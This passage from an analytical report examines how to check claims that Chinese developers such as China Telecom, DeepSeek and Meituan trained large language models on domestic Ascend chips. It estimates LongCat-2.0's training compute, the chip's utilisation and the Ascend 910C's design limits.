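China Telecom then made the broader claim at its official launch on 4 December. 谭 (2026), in *中国电信Xing4.1-Preview*, a report for China Business Journal, describes the chips, the software framework and the whole training process as domestic. The company may have done the post-training on Ascend chips too and left this out of the paper, or it may have used "whole process" loosely. Until it names the hardware it used for post-training, the evidence for the pre-training claim is considerably better than the evidence for the broader one.

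If the post-training ran on other chips, estimates of the computing power that the Ascend cluster delivered would probably change little, since pre-training usually takes most of the computation. Which chips were used matters more for judging the developer's independence from Nvidia. Training an agent requires running the model through huge numbers of practice tasks, and a company that needs Nvidia chips for this is still exposed to export controls.

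Some claims reach readers through several intermediaries. *美 반도체 규제 맞선 中⋯자국산 칩으로 AI 개발 가속* (정, 2026), an article on the South Korean news site iNews24, cites the Global Times in reporting that ByteDance pre-trained a model called Seed-OSS on Chinese chips. The article doesn't give the type or number of chips. Readers would need ByteDance's own account to place the model on the ladder.

It also matters whether a statement describes finished training or training in progress, because a run in progress can still fail or be moved to other hardware. Hu and colleagues write that they are now training Xing 4 models with a trillion parameters on Ascend. *中电信发布基于昇腾超节点训练千亿参数MoE大模型Xing4.1-Preview* (2026), from the business news outlet Yicai (第一财经), links to a November news summary whose headline describes Alibaba's Qwen team as training its next model on chips from T-Head, Alibaba's chip subsidiary.

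The next table gives the least that common phrases establish, provided that the developer is telling the truth.

| Wording | What it establishes at a minimum | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Supports", "adapted for" or "runs on" a chip | Inference works | All training |
| "Trained on" a chip | Some stage of training ran there | Which stage, and how much of it |
| "Continued pre-training on" a chip | The developer trained an existing model further | The original pre-training |
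| "Pre-trained on" a chip | The first stage ran there | Post-training |
| "Trained entirely on" a chip | All stages of the final run took place there | Experiments, synthetic data and any model used as a starting point |

A phrase such as "trained on Ascend" is also imprecise about the hardware. Huawei has sold several generations of Ascend chips, which differ in speed and in who made their dies.

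### Why published weights do not identify the chip

Chinese developers often publish their models' parameters, also called weights. In practice, experts can't work out from these files which chips trained the model, because the files contain only the final numbers, which carry no reliable mark of the hardware.

Different chips produce slightly different results. Computers round numbers after each operation, so the order of additions can change the sum. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds back to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it first adds the two small numbers to get 0.8 and then adds 100, it gets 101. Chips carry out an enormous number of such additions during training.

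But the order also depends on the software and on how the developer divides the work among its chips, so two runs on identical Nvidia clusters can end with different parameters. To tell which differences came from the chip, an outsider would need a second run with the same data and settings, which only the developer could produce.

Developers also try to remove differences between types of hardware before they start training, and the more they remove, the fewer an outsider can find. In one large project, Liu and colleagues found that the model's prediction error followed different curves on two hardware platforms. They traced this to how one software framework applied weight decay, a setting that slightly shrinks the parameters at each step. After they fixed this, the curves matched.

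File formats do not help identify the training hardware either. Faisal notes that China Telecom offers Xing4.1-Preview in PyTorch format, although it trained the model with Huawei's MindSpore framework. One version uses NVFP4, a number format that Nvidia developed. Someone who judged by the format alone would probably conclude that the model was trained on Nvidia chips.

A model's design can give a clue about which chips it was trained on. Hu and colleagues chose 45 wide layers over 60 narrower ones for the larger Xing 4 model because that suited the Ascend 910C. But the clue is weak, because a developer using Nvidia chips could choose the same design for other reasons, and one using Ascend chips could copy a design optimised for Nvidia.

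### Which evidence can confirm the hardware

Since the weights do not settle the matter, outsiders have to rely on other evidence. Such evidence is more useful when it is tied more closely to a particular run and is harder to invent. By these criteria, the main types rank roughly as follows, strongest first.

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Logs and failure statistics for the whole run | That this run took place on these chips | Developers rarely publish them |
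| A named chip and count, with detailed measurements | The size of the run, which readers can check against other numbers | The developer selects what to publish |
| Released training code | That the software can train this kind of model on the chip | The developer may have used other hardware for the released model |
| Statements by the chip's maker | That the maker confirms the customer's account | The maker wants to sell chips |
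| Procurement records | That the developer ordered suitable equipment | The equipment may serve another purpose |
| Satellite images and other pictures of the site | The approximate size and power supply of a data centre | They rarely show the chips, and never which model the chips trained |

Failure statistics are valuable because large clusters break down often and in characteristic ways. In its 2024 paper on Llama 3, Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s and listed their causes, including faults in the chips and their memory. A company that had never operated such a cluster would struggle to invent a plausible list. If a Chinese developer published the same information about Ascend chips, specialists could compare it with their own experience of the hardware.

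A chip name and a count are easy to make up. Detailed measurements make them more credible, but readers should check which cluster the measurements come from. *BitCPM4 CANN 8B*, a page about a family of small language models, gives training speeds for a test system of 16 Ascend 910C cards, but the main run may have used a different number.

Hu and colleagues took most of their measurements for Xing 4 on 1,024 NPUs. They timed 150 separate operations in one layer of the model, several of them specific to its attention design, and published a breakdown of the slowest. They are very unlikely to have produced such figures without training this kind of model on Ascend hardware. They report much less about the full cluster of 8,192 cards, mainly that better management of the host processors raised throughput by 5–10%. They do not publish the number of training tokens or the length of the run, so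 readers cannot yet compare the claimed hardware with the computation the model needed.

第一财经 quotes Huawei's social media account as saying that China Telecom trained Xing4.1-Preview on 8,192 NPUs. This confirmation adds little, because Huawei collaborated on the paper, supplied the chips and benefits from the publicity. A chip maker's statement would be more informative if it contradicted the customer's, for example by giving a smaller number of chips.

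Procurement records come from a separate process, and for state-owned companies they are often public. In November 2026 China Telecom invited bids for about 5,248 AI servers, according to Global Times' *Can China's chips power its AI boom?* (2026). If each server held eight accelerators, a common number, the order would include about 42,000 accelerators. The tender is some evidence of the company's plans, but it cannot confirm which hardware was used for Xing4.1-Preview, because the company had already trained that model when it invited bids. To check the hardware used in past training runs, readers need older records that show who won the contract and when the servers arrived.

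Insider accounts vary too much in value to fit into the ranking. An employee with internal documents could provide better evidence than anything a company publishes, while an unnamed source who repeats industry gossip provides almost none. Insider accounts are more credible when several sources with different interests agree and the report includes how they know.

None of this evidence shows who made the parts of a domestic chip, which a later section covers.

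### When developers stay silent: DeepSeek and Moonshot

Companies that train on Ascend chips have good reasons to publicise it, since Chinese officials welcome the news and Huawei helps to spread it. A company that discloses training on restricted Nvidia chips risks exposing its suppliers to prosecution and losing future access to the chips. So when a Chinese developer publishes a long technical paper without naming its training hardware, it more likely used Nvidia chips than domestic ones, although the omission alone doesn't prove this.

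DeepSeek used to be open about its hardware. Its December 2024 paper on DeepSeek-V3 reported training the model on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s. The H800 was one of the chips with reduced link speeds that Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023, so DeepSeek could have bought them legally.

In June 2025 Reuters quoted a senior US official who said DeepSeek had access to large volumes of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around US export controls. Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters.

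In February 2026 another official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most advanced generation at the time. The official said the chips were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia and expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of their use. The official did not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips.

These allegations are specific enough to take seriously, but outsiders cannot verify them. The US government may have intelligence that it cannot publish, but it had a political interest in showing that China still depended on American chips. Nvidia has an interest in denying that its products reach prohibited customers, and its 2025 reply doesn't rule out that DeepSeek obtained other chips through intermediaries without Nvidia's knowledge.

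The chips' location also matters. Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent Blackwell chips in Malaysia, but the same chips in Inner Mongolia would have suggested smuggling. A report that a Chinese model "used banned chips" should therefore include where the chips were and when the company used them.

Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, said in its 2025 paper on Kimi K2 that it trained the model on H800s. Its staff later said in an online question-and-answer session that their chips were weaker than the best American ones and that they had fewer of them. This is clear evidence about Kimi K2, but not about later models such as Kimi K3. It also does not prove that Moonshot obtained the chips legally, because Moonshot could legally buy H800s before October 2023, but a reseller shipping them from abroad in 2024 would have needed a licence.

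Chinese state media have dismissed such suspicions. In its article on the China Telecom tender, Global Times said attention should go to the equipment that Chinese companies actually deploy instead of "unsubstantiated speculation". Deployment records are better evidence than rumours, but a tender by a state-owned telecoms operator does not show which chips a private company such as DeepSeek or Moonshot uses.

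### DeepSeek's plans for Ascend

DeepSeek is also the best-known case of a developer that reportedly tried to train on Huawei's Ascend chips and failed. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had encouraged the company to use them for R2, the planned successor to its R1 model. According to the newspaper's sources, DeepSeek ran into persistent technical problems and could not complete a successful training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept working on Ascend for inference.

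The report relied on unnamed sources, and DeepSeek did not publish its own account. But it was plausible, because it offered a reason for R2's delay and described a failure that DeepSeek and its supplier both had reason to hide. It covered only one developer's experience. In December of the same year, China Telecom and Huawei reported that they had trained TeleChat3-MoE on 8,192 Ascend devices. China Telecom had adapted its models and software to Ascend over several generations, while DeepSeek had built its training system around Nvidia's chips.

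Since then, Huawei's hardware has been used more with DeepSeek's models. Huawei supported V4 when it came out in April 2026 and claimed to have helped train V4-Flash. In June, the SLAI T-Rex team showed that V4-Pro could be post-trained on Huawei's Ascend chips. Neither is a case of DeepSeek pre-training a large model of its own on Ascend.

TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) summarised a report of 3 November in the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily, which cited several industry sources. According to that report, DeepSeek has so far used Ascend chips mainly for inference but plans to train V5 on them. This is still only a plan, and what happened with R2 is a reason to wait for the result. If DeepSeek releases V5 as an Ascend-trained model, the most useful details will be whether pre-training started from scratch on those chips, how many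 tokens and cards it took, and whether the company had to move any stage back to Nvidia.

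## Checking the published numbers: LongCat-2.0

Meituan released LongCat-2.0 on 30 June 2026. Unlike China Telecom with Xing 4, it published enough numbers for readers to calculate how much computation the training run used, from both the model and the hardware.

### What Meituan announced

Meituan made its claims in a model card, a blog post in English and posts in Chinese, and these sources differ in some details.

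| Quantity | Published figure |
|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1.6 trillion |
| Active parameters | About 48 billion on average, from 33 to 56 billion depending on the token |
| Pre-training tokens | More than 35 trillion, or more than 30 trillion in some launch reports |
| Accelerators | More than 50,000 |
| Pace in steady state | More than 1 trillion tokens a day |
| Duration | A little over a month |
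| Stability | No rollbacks and no irrecoverable loss spikes |

The model card, *LongCat-2.0*, gives the parameter counts, the 35 trillion tokens and the claim about stability. A loss spike is a sudden jump in the model's prediction error, and a rollback means returning to an earlier checkpoint and repeating part of the training. The range of active parameters, the daily pace and the lower token count come from *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布* (杨, 2026), a launch report on the Chinese technology site DoNews. The Chinese outlet 数智前线 quotes Meituan on the duration in *美团跑通国产算力万亿模型，探索始于2023年* (2026).

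Meituan calls the chips Chinese only in some of its statements. Nugraha (2026), in *LongCat 2.0*, a review for the software company eesel, found that the words "domestic", "China" and "Chinese" do not appear in Meituan's English blog post, which refers to "over 50K AI ASICs" and "alternative hardware platforms". An ASIC is a chip designed for one kind of work. Google's TPU is one, so the English post alone doesn't rule out American chips. But Meituan has said elsewhere that it can now train large models "on domestic computing clusters", according to The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia*.

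News reports, including The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*, also repeated Meituan's claim that LongCat-2.0 was the world's first trillion-parameter system trained and run entirely on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips. The claim depends on the size of the cluster, because six months earlier China Telecom had reported training a model with 1.1 trillion parameters on 8,192 Ascend devices.

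### From tokens to computation

The rule for training compute needs only two of the published figures:

6 × 48 × 10⁹ × 35 × 10¹² ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

With 30 trillion tokens, the result is 8.6 × 10²⁴, or 14% less. Both token counts are minimums, and the lower one may be an older or more cautious figure for the same total.

The right number of active parameters to use is the average, because LongCat-2.0 uses fewer parameters on easy tokens than on hard ones. Some of its experts are "zero-computation experts", sub-networks that return a token unchanged. Using the top of the range, 56 billion, would overestimate the run's compute by about 17%.

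Anyone can check the total parameter count from the released files. Nugraha gives the size of the 16-bit version as 3.55 terabytes. Each parameter takes two bytes in this format, so the files hold nearly 1.8 trillion parameters, about 11% more than the published 1.6 trillion. Meituan may have left out a table of 135 billion parameters that the model uses to look up short sequences of tokens, which could explain part of the difference. The difference has little effect on the compute estimate.

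The rule leaves out several kinds of work:

- **Long texts.** Meituan trained the model on hundreds of billions of tokens in texts of up to a million tokens, where relating each token to the others takes extra computation. If these tokens were 1% of the total and each cost ten times what the rule assumes, they would add 9%.
- **Repeated calculations.** To save memory, the chips discarded some intermediate results and calculated them again later. By convention, neither training compute nor utilisation includes this repetition, so the chips were busier than a utilisation figure suggests.
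- **Post-training.** Meituan has not published the amount.
- **Experiments and abandoned runs.** Epoch AI treats these as a separate quantity. For the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu), it compares the estimated cost of their final training runs with everything they reported spending on computing.

The model also looks up entries in a table, which takes almost no arithmetic, so the rule overestimates the computation if Meituan counts those entries among its 48 billion active parameters. None of the known omissions in pre-training seems large enough to change the result by a factor of two, so 10²⁵ FLOP is a reasonable working figure.

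### From the daily pace to the speed of each chip

At 1 trillion tokens a day, the cluster performed 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP a day, or 3.3 × 10¹⁸ per second. Dividing by 50,000 gives the useful work of each accelerator:

3.3 × 10¹⁸ ÷ 50,000 ≈ 67 trillion FLOP per second

At that pace, training on 35 trillion tokens would take 35 days, which fits Meituan's "little over a month". The run would have used 42 million accelerator-hours (50,000 accelerators × 35 days × 24 hours).

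This total suggests that the model card originally gave the wrong unit for the length of the run. Before Meituan released the weights on 6 July, the card said "millions of accelerator-hours", but even 9 million hours is only seven and a half days on 50,000 accelerators. When Nugraha quoted the card in August, it said "millions of accelerator-days". That roughly fits the calculated total of 1.75 million accelerator-days, so Meituan probably corrected the unit.

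The figures for tokens, pace and duration are therefore consistent with each other, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because Meituan published all three and any two determine the third. The number of accelerators allows a more useful test, because readers can use it to compare the run with a physical limit, the chip's peak speed. For that, they need to know which chip Meituan used.

### How outsiders identified the chip

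Meituan has not named the chip or its maker. Outsiders mostly settled on Huawei's Ascend 910C, using clues of very different quality.

The best clue to who made the chips is the software Meituan used. In a WeChat post reported by Shen (2026) in *Meituan debuts China's biggest AI model trained on local chips*, Meituan said it had used the Huawei Collective Communication Library (HCCL) to make training more stable. HCCL moves data between Huawei's Ascend chips, so a developer would have no reason to use it on another company's chips.

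数智前线 reported from its own unnamed sources that the cluster consisted of Ascend chips and that Meituan was one of the largest internet companies buying them. This account fits with the fact that Meituan presented a preview of the model at a Huawei Cloud conference on 5 June.

Memory helps to identify the chip's generation, but it can't by itself distinguish Huawei's 910C from the older 910B. Meituan wrote in the English post that its accelerators had "significantly less per-device memory than an H800 (80 GB)". The newsletter xyzlabs, in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, notes that people who inferred that the chip was the 910C pointed to its 64 gigabytes of memory per die. The 910B also has 64 gigabytes.

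The cluster's design suggests that the chips are 910Cs. Meituan described supernodes of up to 48 machines. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a supernode built from 910Cs, also has 48 servers, which hold 384 chip packages.

Network speed, another popular clue, is a poor guide to the accelerators because many data centres use 200-gigabit-per-second network cards, whichever accelerators they have. Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a browser company's summary of Meituan's post, mentions these cards in connection with inference, so the training cluster may not have used them.

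Huawei, Moore Threads and MetaX all confirmed that their chips supported the model, according to China Economic Review's *China’s Meituan open-sources AI model built on Chinese chips* (2026). As with DeepSeek-V4, these announcements show only that the chips can run the model, not that they were used to train it.

The dates and the memory make it unlikely that Meituan trained LongCat-2.0 on the Atlas 950, Huawei's next supernode, which uses newer Ascend chips. An ambiguous remark by the commentator TP Huang in TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6-trillion-parameter LLM* could be read to mean that it did. Developers were already using a preview of the model in late April, so a pre-training run of more than a month must have begun by about mid-March. Huawei had scheduled the Atlas 950 for the last quarter of 2026, and it had announced at least 128 gigabytes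 of memory for each Ascend 950 chip.

The 910C is therefore the most likely chip, though Meituan could settle the question by naming the chip it used. If it was the 910C, the training run may have depended on foreign dies and memory.

### Cards or dies: 9% or 18% utilisation

In a 2025 paper on the CloudMatrix 384, Huawei engineers gave the 910C's peak 16-bit speed as about 752 trillion FLOP per second per package, or 376 trillion per die. SemiAnalysis put the package at 780 trillion. The next table uses Huawei's figure and shows how much the result depends on what Meituan counted.

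| | 50,000 packages | 50,000 dies |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the cluster in H100-equivalents | 38,000 | 19,000 |
| Utilisation at 1 trillion tokens a day | 9% | 18% |
| Utilisation if 35 trillion tokens took 31 days | 10% | 20% |
| Length of the run if utilisation had been 30% | 10 days | 21 days |

Meituan probably counted dies rather than whole packages. It wrote that its accelerators had much less memory than an H800, which is true of a single 910C die, but a whole package has 128 gigabytes, more than an H800. Meituan seems to use the Chinese word for "card" in the same way. *LongCat‑2.5 正式开源* (杨, 2026), an article on the model's successor, describes the difficulty of working with domestic chips that have less than 80 gigabytes "per card".

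The utilisation figures support the same conclusion. Utilisation of 18% would be just below the usual range of 20% to 60%, while 9% would suggest that something was wrong. But low utilisation is possible on Ascend chips. *SLAI T-Rex* reports an initial figure of 11.67% for post-training a model of almost the same size on 910Cs. The next section explains why these chips tend to deliver less of their peak speed.

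If Meituan did count dies, it used about 25,000 packages, half as many as most readers of the headline would assume. That wouldn't change the total computation, but it would change the estimates of how much hardware China needed to produce it and how efficiently Meituan used that hardware.

### Where the claims conflict

xyzlabs repeats a figure of "over 30% MFU" from a Chinese article that it does not name. This does not fit the other numbers. At 30% utilisation, 50,000 dies would have processed 35 trillion tokens in about three weeks, and 50,000 packages would have needed only ten days. Perhaps someone measured the 30% on a smaller test cluster or during a favourable part of the run. Someone could also have divided by a lower peak speed than the official one. Until Meituan explains the figure, the derived 18% is a better estimate of what the whole cluster achieved.

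Meituan also published improvements without the starting values. 杨 reports that utilisation rose "1.5 times", which in Chinese, as in English, can mean either that it reached 1.5 times its old level or that it grew by 150%. If the final value was 18%, it started at 12% or about 7%. In the English post, Meituan claimed that training throughput improved by more than 35% over a "naive implementation". For the same model on the same chips, throughput and utilisation rise by the same proportion, so the two improvements must have different starting points.

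Meituan's figure for the number of supernodes is plainly wrong. As Nugraha points out, Meituan wrote of more than 50,000 accelerators in one sentence and "tens of thousands" of supernodes in another. Ten thousand full CloudMatrix supernodes would contain 3.8 million packages, more than twice as many units as Huawei is expected to make in 2026. Meituan would need about 130 supernodes to hold 50,000 packages, or about 65 to hold 50,000 dies. It probably meant tens of thousands of accelerators arranged in supernodes.

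xyzlabs itself maintained that Meituan had never officially stated the number of cards, and reported estimates of 50,000 to 60,000. Nugraha's quotation from the English post settles the minimum. With 60,000 dies, utilisation would fall from 18% to 15%.

### What "no rollbacks" leaves out

A cluster of this size cannot run for a month without faults. Meta's 419 interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s give a rough idea of what to expect. If Meituan's accelerators had failed at the same rate, the run would have had about 830 interruptions:

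419 × (50,000 ÷ 16,384) × (35 ÷ 54) ≈ 830

That is about 24 failures a day, or 12 if the 50,000 are dies in 25,000 packages and each package fails as often as an H100. If each of 24 failures stopped training for ten minutes, the stops would take up four hours a day. Meituan's claim must therefore mean only that it never had to go back to an old checkpoint because the training itself had gone wrong.

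杨's report supports this reading. Meituan said it had cut the average daily failure rate by more than 70% with automatic recovery and the ability to add or remove cards during training, but it did not give the rate before or after. The cut could have been from 100 failures a day to just under 30, or from ten to just under three, and the second cluster would be much more reliable.

The daily pace has the same gap. "Steady state" normally excludes time lost to faults and restarts, so the average pace was lower than the steady one. If a developer reports both, readers can calculate how much of the month the cluster was running productively.

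Meituan did not publish a technical paper on LongCat-2.0, and by August it had not answered a question about one that a user had asked on 5 July. It had published papers on earlier LongCat models. Four additions would make the case much stronger:

- the name of the chip and whether "accelerator" means a die or a package
- the total accelerator-hours, including restarts
- utilisation over the whole run, with the peak speed behind it
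- a log of faults and of earlier attempts that Meituan abandoned

Failed attempts matter because the successful run may have been the third or fourth. According to 数智前线, Meituan began working with Chinese chips in 2023. To reach the same result, a new customer might need far more time and hardware than the successful month-long run used.

Despite these gaps, the announcement is fairly credible. The main numbers are consistent with each other and imply a believable speed for the most likely chip. The claimed speed is also unflattering, and a company that invented a run to impress readers would probably have chosen numbers that implied higher utilisation. Meituan supplied every figure except the chip's peak speed, so none of this is independent confirmation.

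### How LongCat-2.0 compares with other large runs

LongCat-2.0 was a large training run by Chinese standards. Its predecessor had 27 billion active parameters, and Meituan trained it on more than 20 trillion tokens within 30 days, according to the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2025). Training LongCat-2.0 took about three times as much computation.

| Model | Training compute in FLOP | Compared with LongCat-2.0 |
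|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash (2025) | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | 0.3 times |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.3 times |
| LongCat-2.0 (2026) | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 times |
| Grok 4 (2025) | About 5 × 10²⁶ | About 50 times |

The first four figures come from the rule. The last is Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for xAI's Grok 4, whose post-training stage was unusually large. That estimate includes post-training, while the other figures leave it out.

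It is uncertain whether LongCat-2.0 is China's largest training run. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters, so its pre-training would have taken almost as much computation as LongCat-2.0's if DeepSeek used a similar number of tokens. Alibaba said in 2025 that it had trained Qwen3-Max on 36 trillion tokens, but it did not publish the number of active parameters, so we cannot use the rule to estimate that model's training computation.

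LongCat-2.0's distance from the American frontier is much clearer. Meta had used almost four times as much computation two years earlier, and Grok 4 was a year old when Meituan announced its model. American developers now rarely publish the inputs for such estimates, but all of Colossus 2, running at 30% utilisation, could do the computation for LongCat-2.0 in about eight hours.

That comparison uses the site's full capacity, which its owner may never devote to one run. The gap in company spending is less extreme. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu together, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Meituan is bigger than either MiniMax or Zhipu, but it too would need far more than one successful month on 50,000 accelerators to close such a gap.

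The run is still large for domestic hardware. In *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026), Epoch AI's best guess was that Chinese laboratories rarely pre-trained large models on domestic chips. LongCat-2.0, which used about a quarter of the computation of Llama 3.1 405B, is one of the exceptions.

### How good the model is

Benchmark results can indicate whether the training worked, but not which hardware was used. Chips that make small, undetected errors for weeks could process 35 trillion tokens and still produce a poor model.

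Meituan compared LongCat-2.0 with several American models on ten benchmarks. Nugraha's copy of the table includes these scores:

| Benchmark | What it tests | LongCat-2.0 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Repairing real software | 59.5 | 58.6 | 69.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Tasks on a computer's command line | 70.8 | 73.8 | 78.9 |
| GPQA-diamond | Graduate-level science | 88.9 | 93.6 | 92.4 |
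| IMO-AnswerBench | Competition mathematics | 81.8 | 79.5 | 75.3 |

LongCat-2.0 trails Claude Opus 4.8 in seven rows of the full table and leads in three, although Nugraha concludes that it trails in every row. It matters more that Meituan ran most of its own tests and took most of its competitors' scores from their developers' reports, so the models did not all work under the same conditions. Meituan also corrected SWE-bench tasks it considered faulty, which could easily account for LongCat-2.0's 0.9-point lead over GPT-5.5. It included no other open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's or Moonshot's, although these are LongCat-2.0's closest competitors.

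In July, TechRadar noted that neither the testing company Artificial Analysis nor Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers, had ranked LongCat-2.0 yet. A score from an independent tester that runs all models under the same conditions would be better evidence than Meituan's table.

The early independent evidence came mainly from users. For about two months before the launch, developers could use a model called Owl Alpha on OpenRouter, a service offering many models, without knowing who had made it. Users later identified it as LongCat-2.0. One user who had run 3.6 billion tokens through it found it less clever than the leading models but good at following instructions and carrying out long plans. Another complained that it ignored prompts and was far worse than GPT-5.5.

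The model was also among the three most used on OpenRouter. But Owl Alpha was free, as Nugraha notes, and a free model can attract heavy use without being among the best. xyzlabs took the heavy use as strong evidence of quality because, it said, developers were paying for every token. By September, when Meituan was charging for access, Tabbit reported that OpenRouter had measured errors in 0.9% of the model's attempts to use software tools.

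Together, the users' reports describe a competent model somewhat behind the best American ones. That makes a serious hidden fault in the training unlikely. The reports are weaker evidence about how much the domestic chips held the model back, because data and post-training also affect quality.

Meituan released a successor, LongCat-2.5, in November 2026. It has the same 1.6 trillion total and roughly 48 billion active parameters, and Meituan again adapted it to domestic chips. 杨 reports that a new way of dividing the work raised the speed of each card by 86% in fine-tuning on long texts. The article describes fine-tuning and practice on agent tasks in detail but gives no token count for a new pre-training run. Meituan may have trained LongCat-2.5 from scratch or started from a LongCat-2.0 checkpoint, and only training from scratch would have repeated the most demanding part of its work.

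## What it costs to train on Ascend chips

Each of Meituan's chips probably did useful work at 18% of its peak speed. Compared with running at 36%, that has the same effect as having half as many chips. Part of the loss on Ascend comes from the hardware's design, which engineers can only work around. The rest comes from software that is newer than Nvidia's, and Huawei and its customers have been reducing that loss quickly.

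### The design of the Ascend 910C

Each of the 910C's two dies has 24 matrix cores and 48 vector cores, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). Matrix cores multiply large tables of numbers, which is most of the arithmetic in a language model. Vector cores do nearly everything else, such as adding numbers, converting them between formats, and computing parts of attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones.

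*TeleChat to Xing4*, by China Telecom's engineers, describes Ascend's matrix cores as strong and its vector cores and memory bandwidth as tighter limits. *SLAI T-Rex* reports measurements of this imbalance on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The main matrix multiplications kept the matrix cores busy 85% to 95% of the time. Operations on the vector cores took up more than a third of all computing time, but the cores were calculating for only about 15% of that time and spent most of the rest moving data.

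The next table compares a 910C package with three Nvidia chips. The memory figures for the Nvidia chips come from Nvidia's data sheets. The B300's peak speed comes from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model trained on that chip.

| | Ascend 910C | H100 | H200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP per second) | 752 | 989 | 989 | 2,250 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 128 | 80 | 141 | 288 |
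| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 3.2 | 3.35 | 4.8 | 8 |
| Peak operations per byte of bandwidth | 235 | 295 | 206 | 281 |

The last row is surprising because it means the 910C has more bandwidth relative to its speed than the H100. But the 910C also needs more bandwidth. *AMLA* (2025) explains that its matrix and vector cores have separate memories, so any result passed from one kind of core to the other has to travel through a shared cache or the HBM. Attention alternates between matrix and vector work, so it is poorly suited to this chip.

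Memory is also tighter than the table suggests, because training software treats each die as a separate device with 64 gigabytes. Developers therefore have to recalculate more intermediate results instead of storing them. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with a 505-billion-parameter model in which the dies repeated the forward calculation for 47 of 51 layers. The forward calculation is usually counted as a third of the useful work, so repetition made up nearly a quarter of all the arithmetic in that test.

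The 910C also lacks native support for FP8, an 8-bit format for decimal numbers. The H100 and later Nvidia chips run twice as fast in FP8 as in 16-bit formats, and DeepSeek used FP8 for much of V3's training. The 910C supports 8-bit whole numbers, but these are mainly useful for inference.

Within one of Huawei's supernodes, which it calls SuperPoDs, each Ascend package can send 392 gigabytes per second to the others. Between SuperPoDs the figure falls to 50, about an eighth. *StrataCL* (Hu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found that a die needs 24 of its 48 vector cores to use the faster links fully, and vector cores were already in short supply.

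The clearest disadvantage of Ascend chips is their power consumption. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 draws about 559 kilowatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per package including servers, switches and optical links. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, draws about 145 kilowatts. Huawei's system needs about 2.3 times as much electricity for the same peak speed.

### How China Telecom shortened a training step

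*TeleChat to Xing4* gives timings for individual improvements. The engineers timed a training step, in which the model processes a batch of text and then updates its parameters once. They ran the 285-billion-parameter model on 1,024 NPUs, with 16 sequences of 262,144 tokens in each batch.

They started with a pipeline. The first group of chips holds the first layers of the model, the next group holds the following layers, and the batch passes through in small pieces called micro-batches. The last group has nothing to do until the first piece reaches it, and the first group then waits while the others finish. Engineers call this idle time a bubble. With p groups and m micro-batches, its share of the step is:

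(p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1)

The paper's example has four groups and eight micro-batches, so the chips are idle for 3 of every 11 time slots, or 27%. This figure is theoretical, not a measurement of China Telecom's cluster. More micro-batches would reduce the idle time, but long sequences leave room for only a few at a time.

The table shows what the engineers changed and how long a step took afterwards.

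| Set-up | Seconds per step | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline with four groups | 36.4 | |
| Pipeline with interleaved groups | 34.2 | 36.4 |
| No pipeline, with sharding inside each SuperPoD | 31.8 | 36.4 |
| Sharding and a more efficient optimiser | 28.9 | 31.8 |
| The same, with selective recalculation | 26.9 | 28.9 |
| The same optimiser and sharding, with earlier corrections for the indexer | 24.5 | 28.9 |

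Under **sharding**, every chip works on all the layers but stores only a slice of the parameters. Just before a layer runs, the chips collect the missing slices from each other, then delete them afterwards. This removes the bubble but requires constant communication. China Telecom therefore kept the slices of each copy of the model within one SuperPoD, so only the summed corrections had to cross the slower links. The step became 12.6% shorter, compared with 27% in the example, presumably because collecting the slices also takes time.

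**The optimiser** turns corrections into new parameter values. China Telecom uses Muon, which needs a whole table of parameters at once, but sharding splits each table across chips. In the first version, every chip that held a slice of a table assembled the whole table and repeated the same calculation. The engineers then assigned each table to one chip, which saved another 2.9 seconds.

**Selective recalculation.** Instead of recalculating whole layers, the chips kept those results that took a long time to produce and little memory to store.

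Xing 4 uses a component called an indexer to select which earlier tokens the model attends to. The engineers calculated the indexer's corrections straight after each layer, so the chips could free the related memory sooner.

The last two changes were separate experiments, each starting from 28.9 seconds. If their effects multiplied, a step with both would take about 23 seconds, but the paper doesn't report that combination. At the best measured step time, 24.5 seconds, the same chips processed 49% more text per second than at the start.

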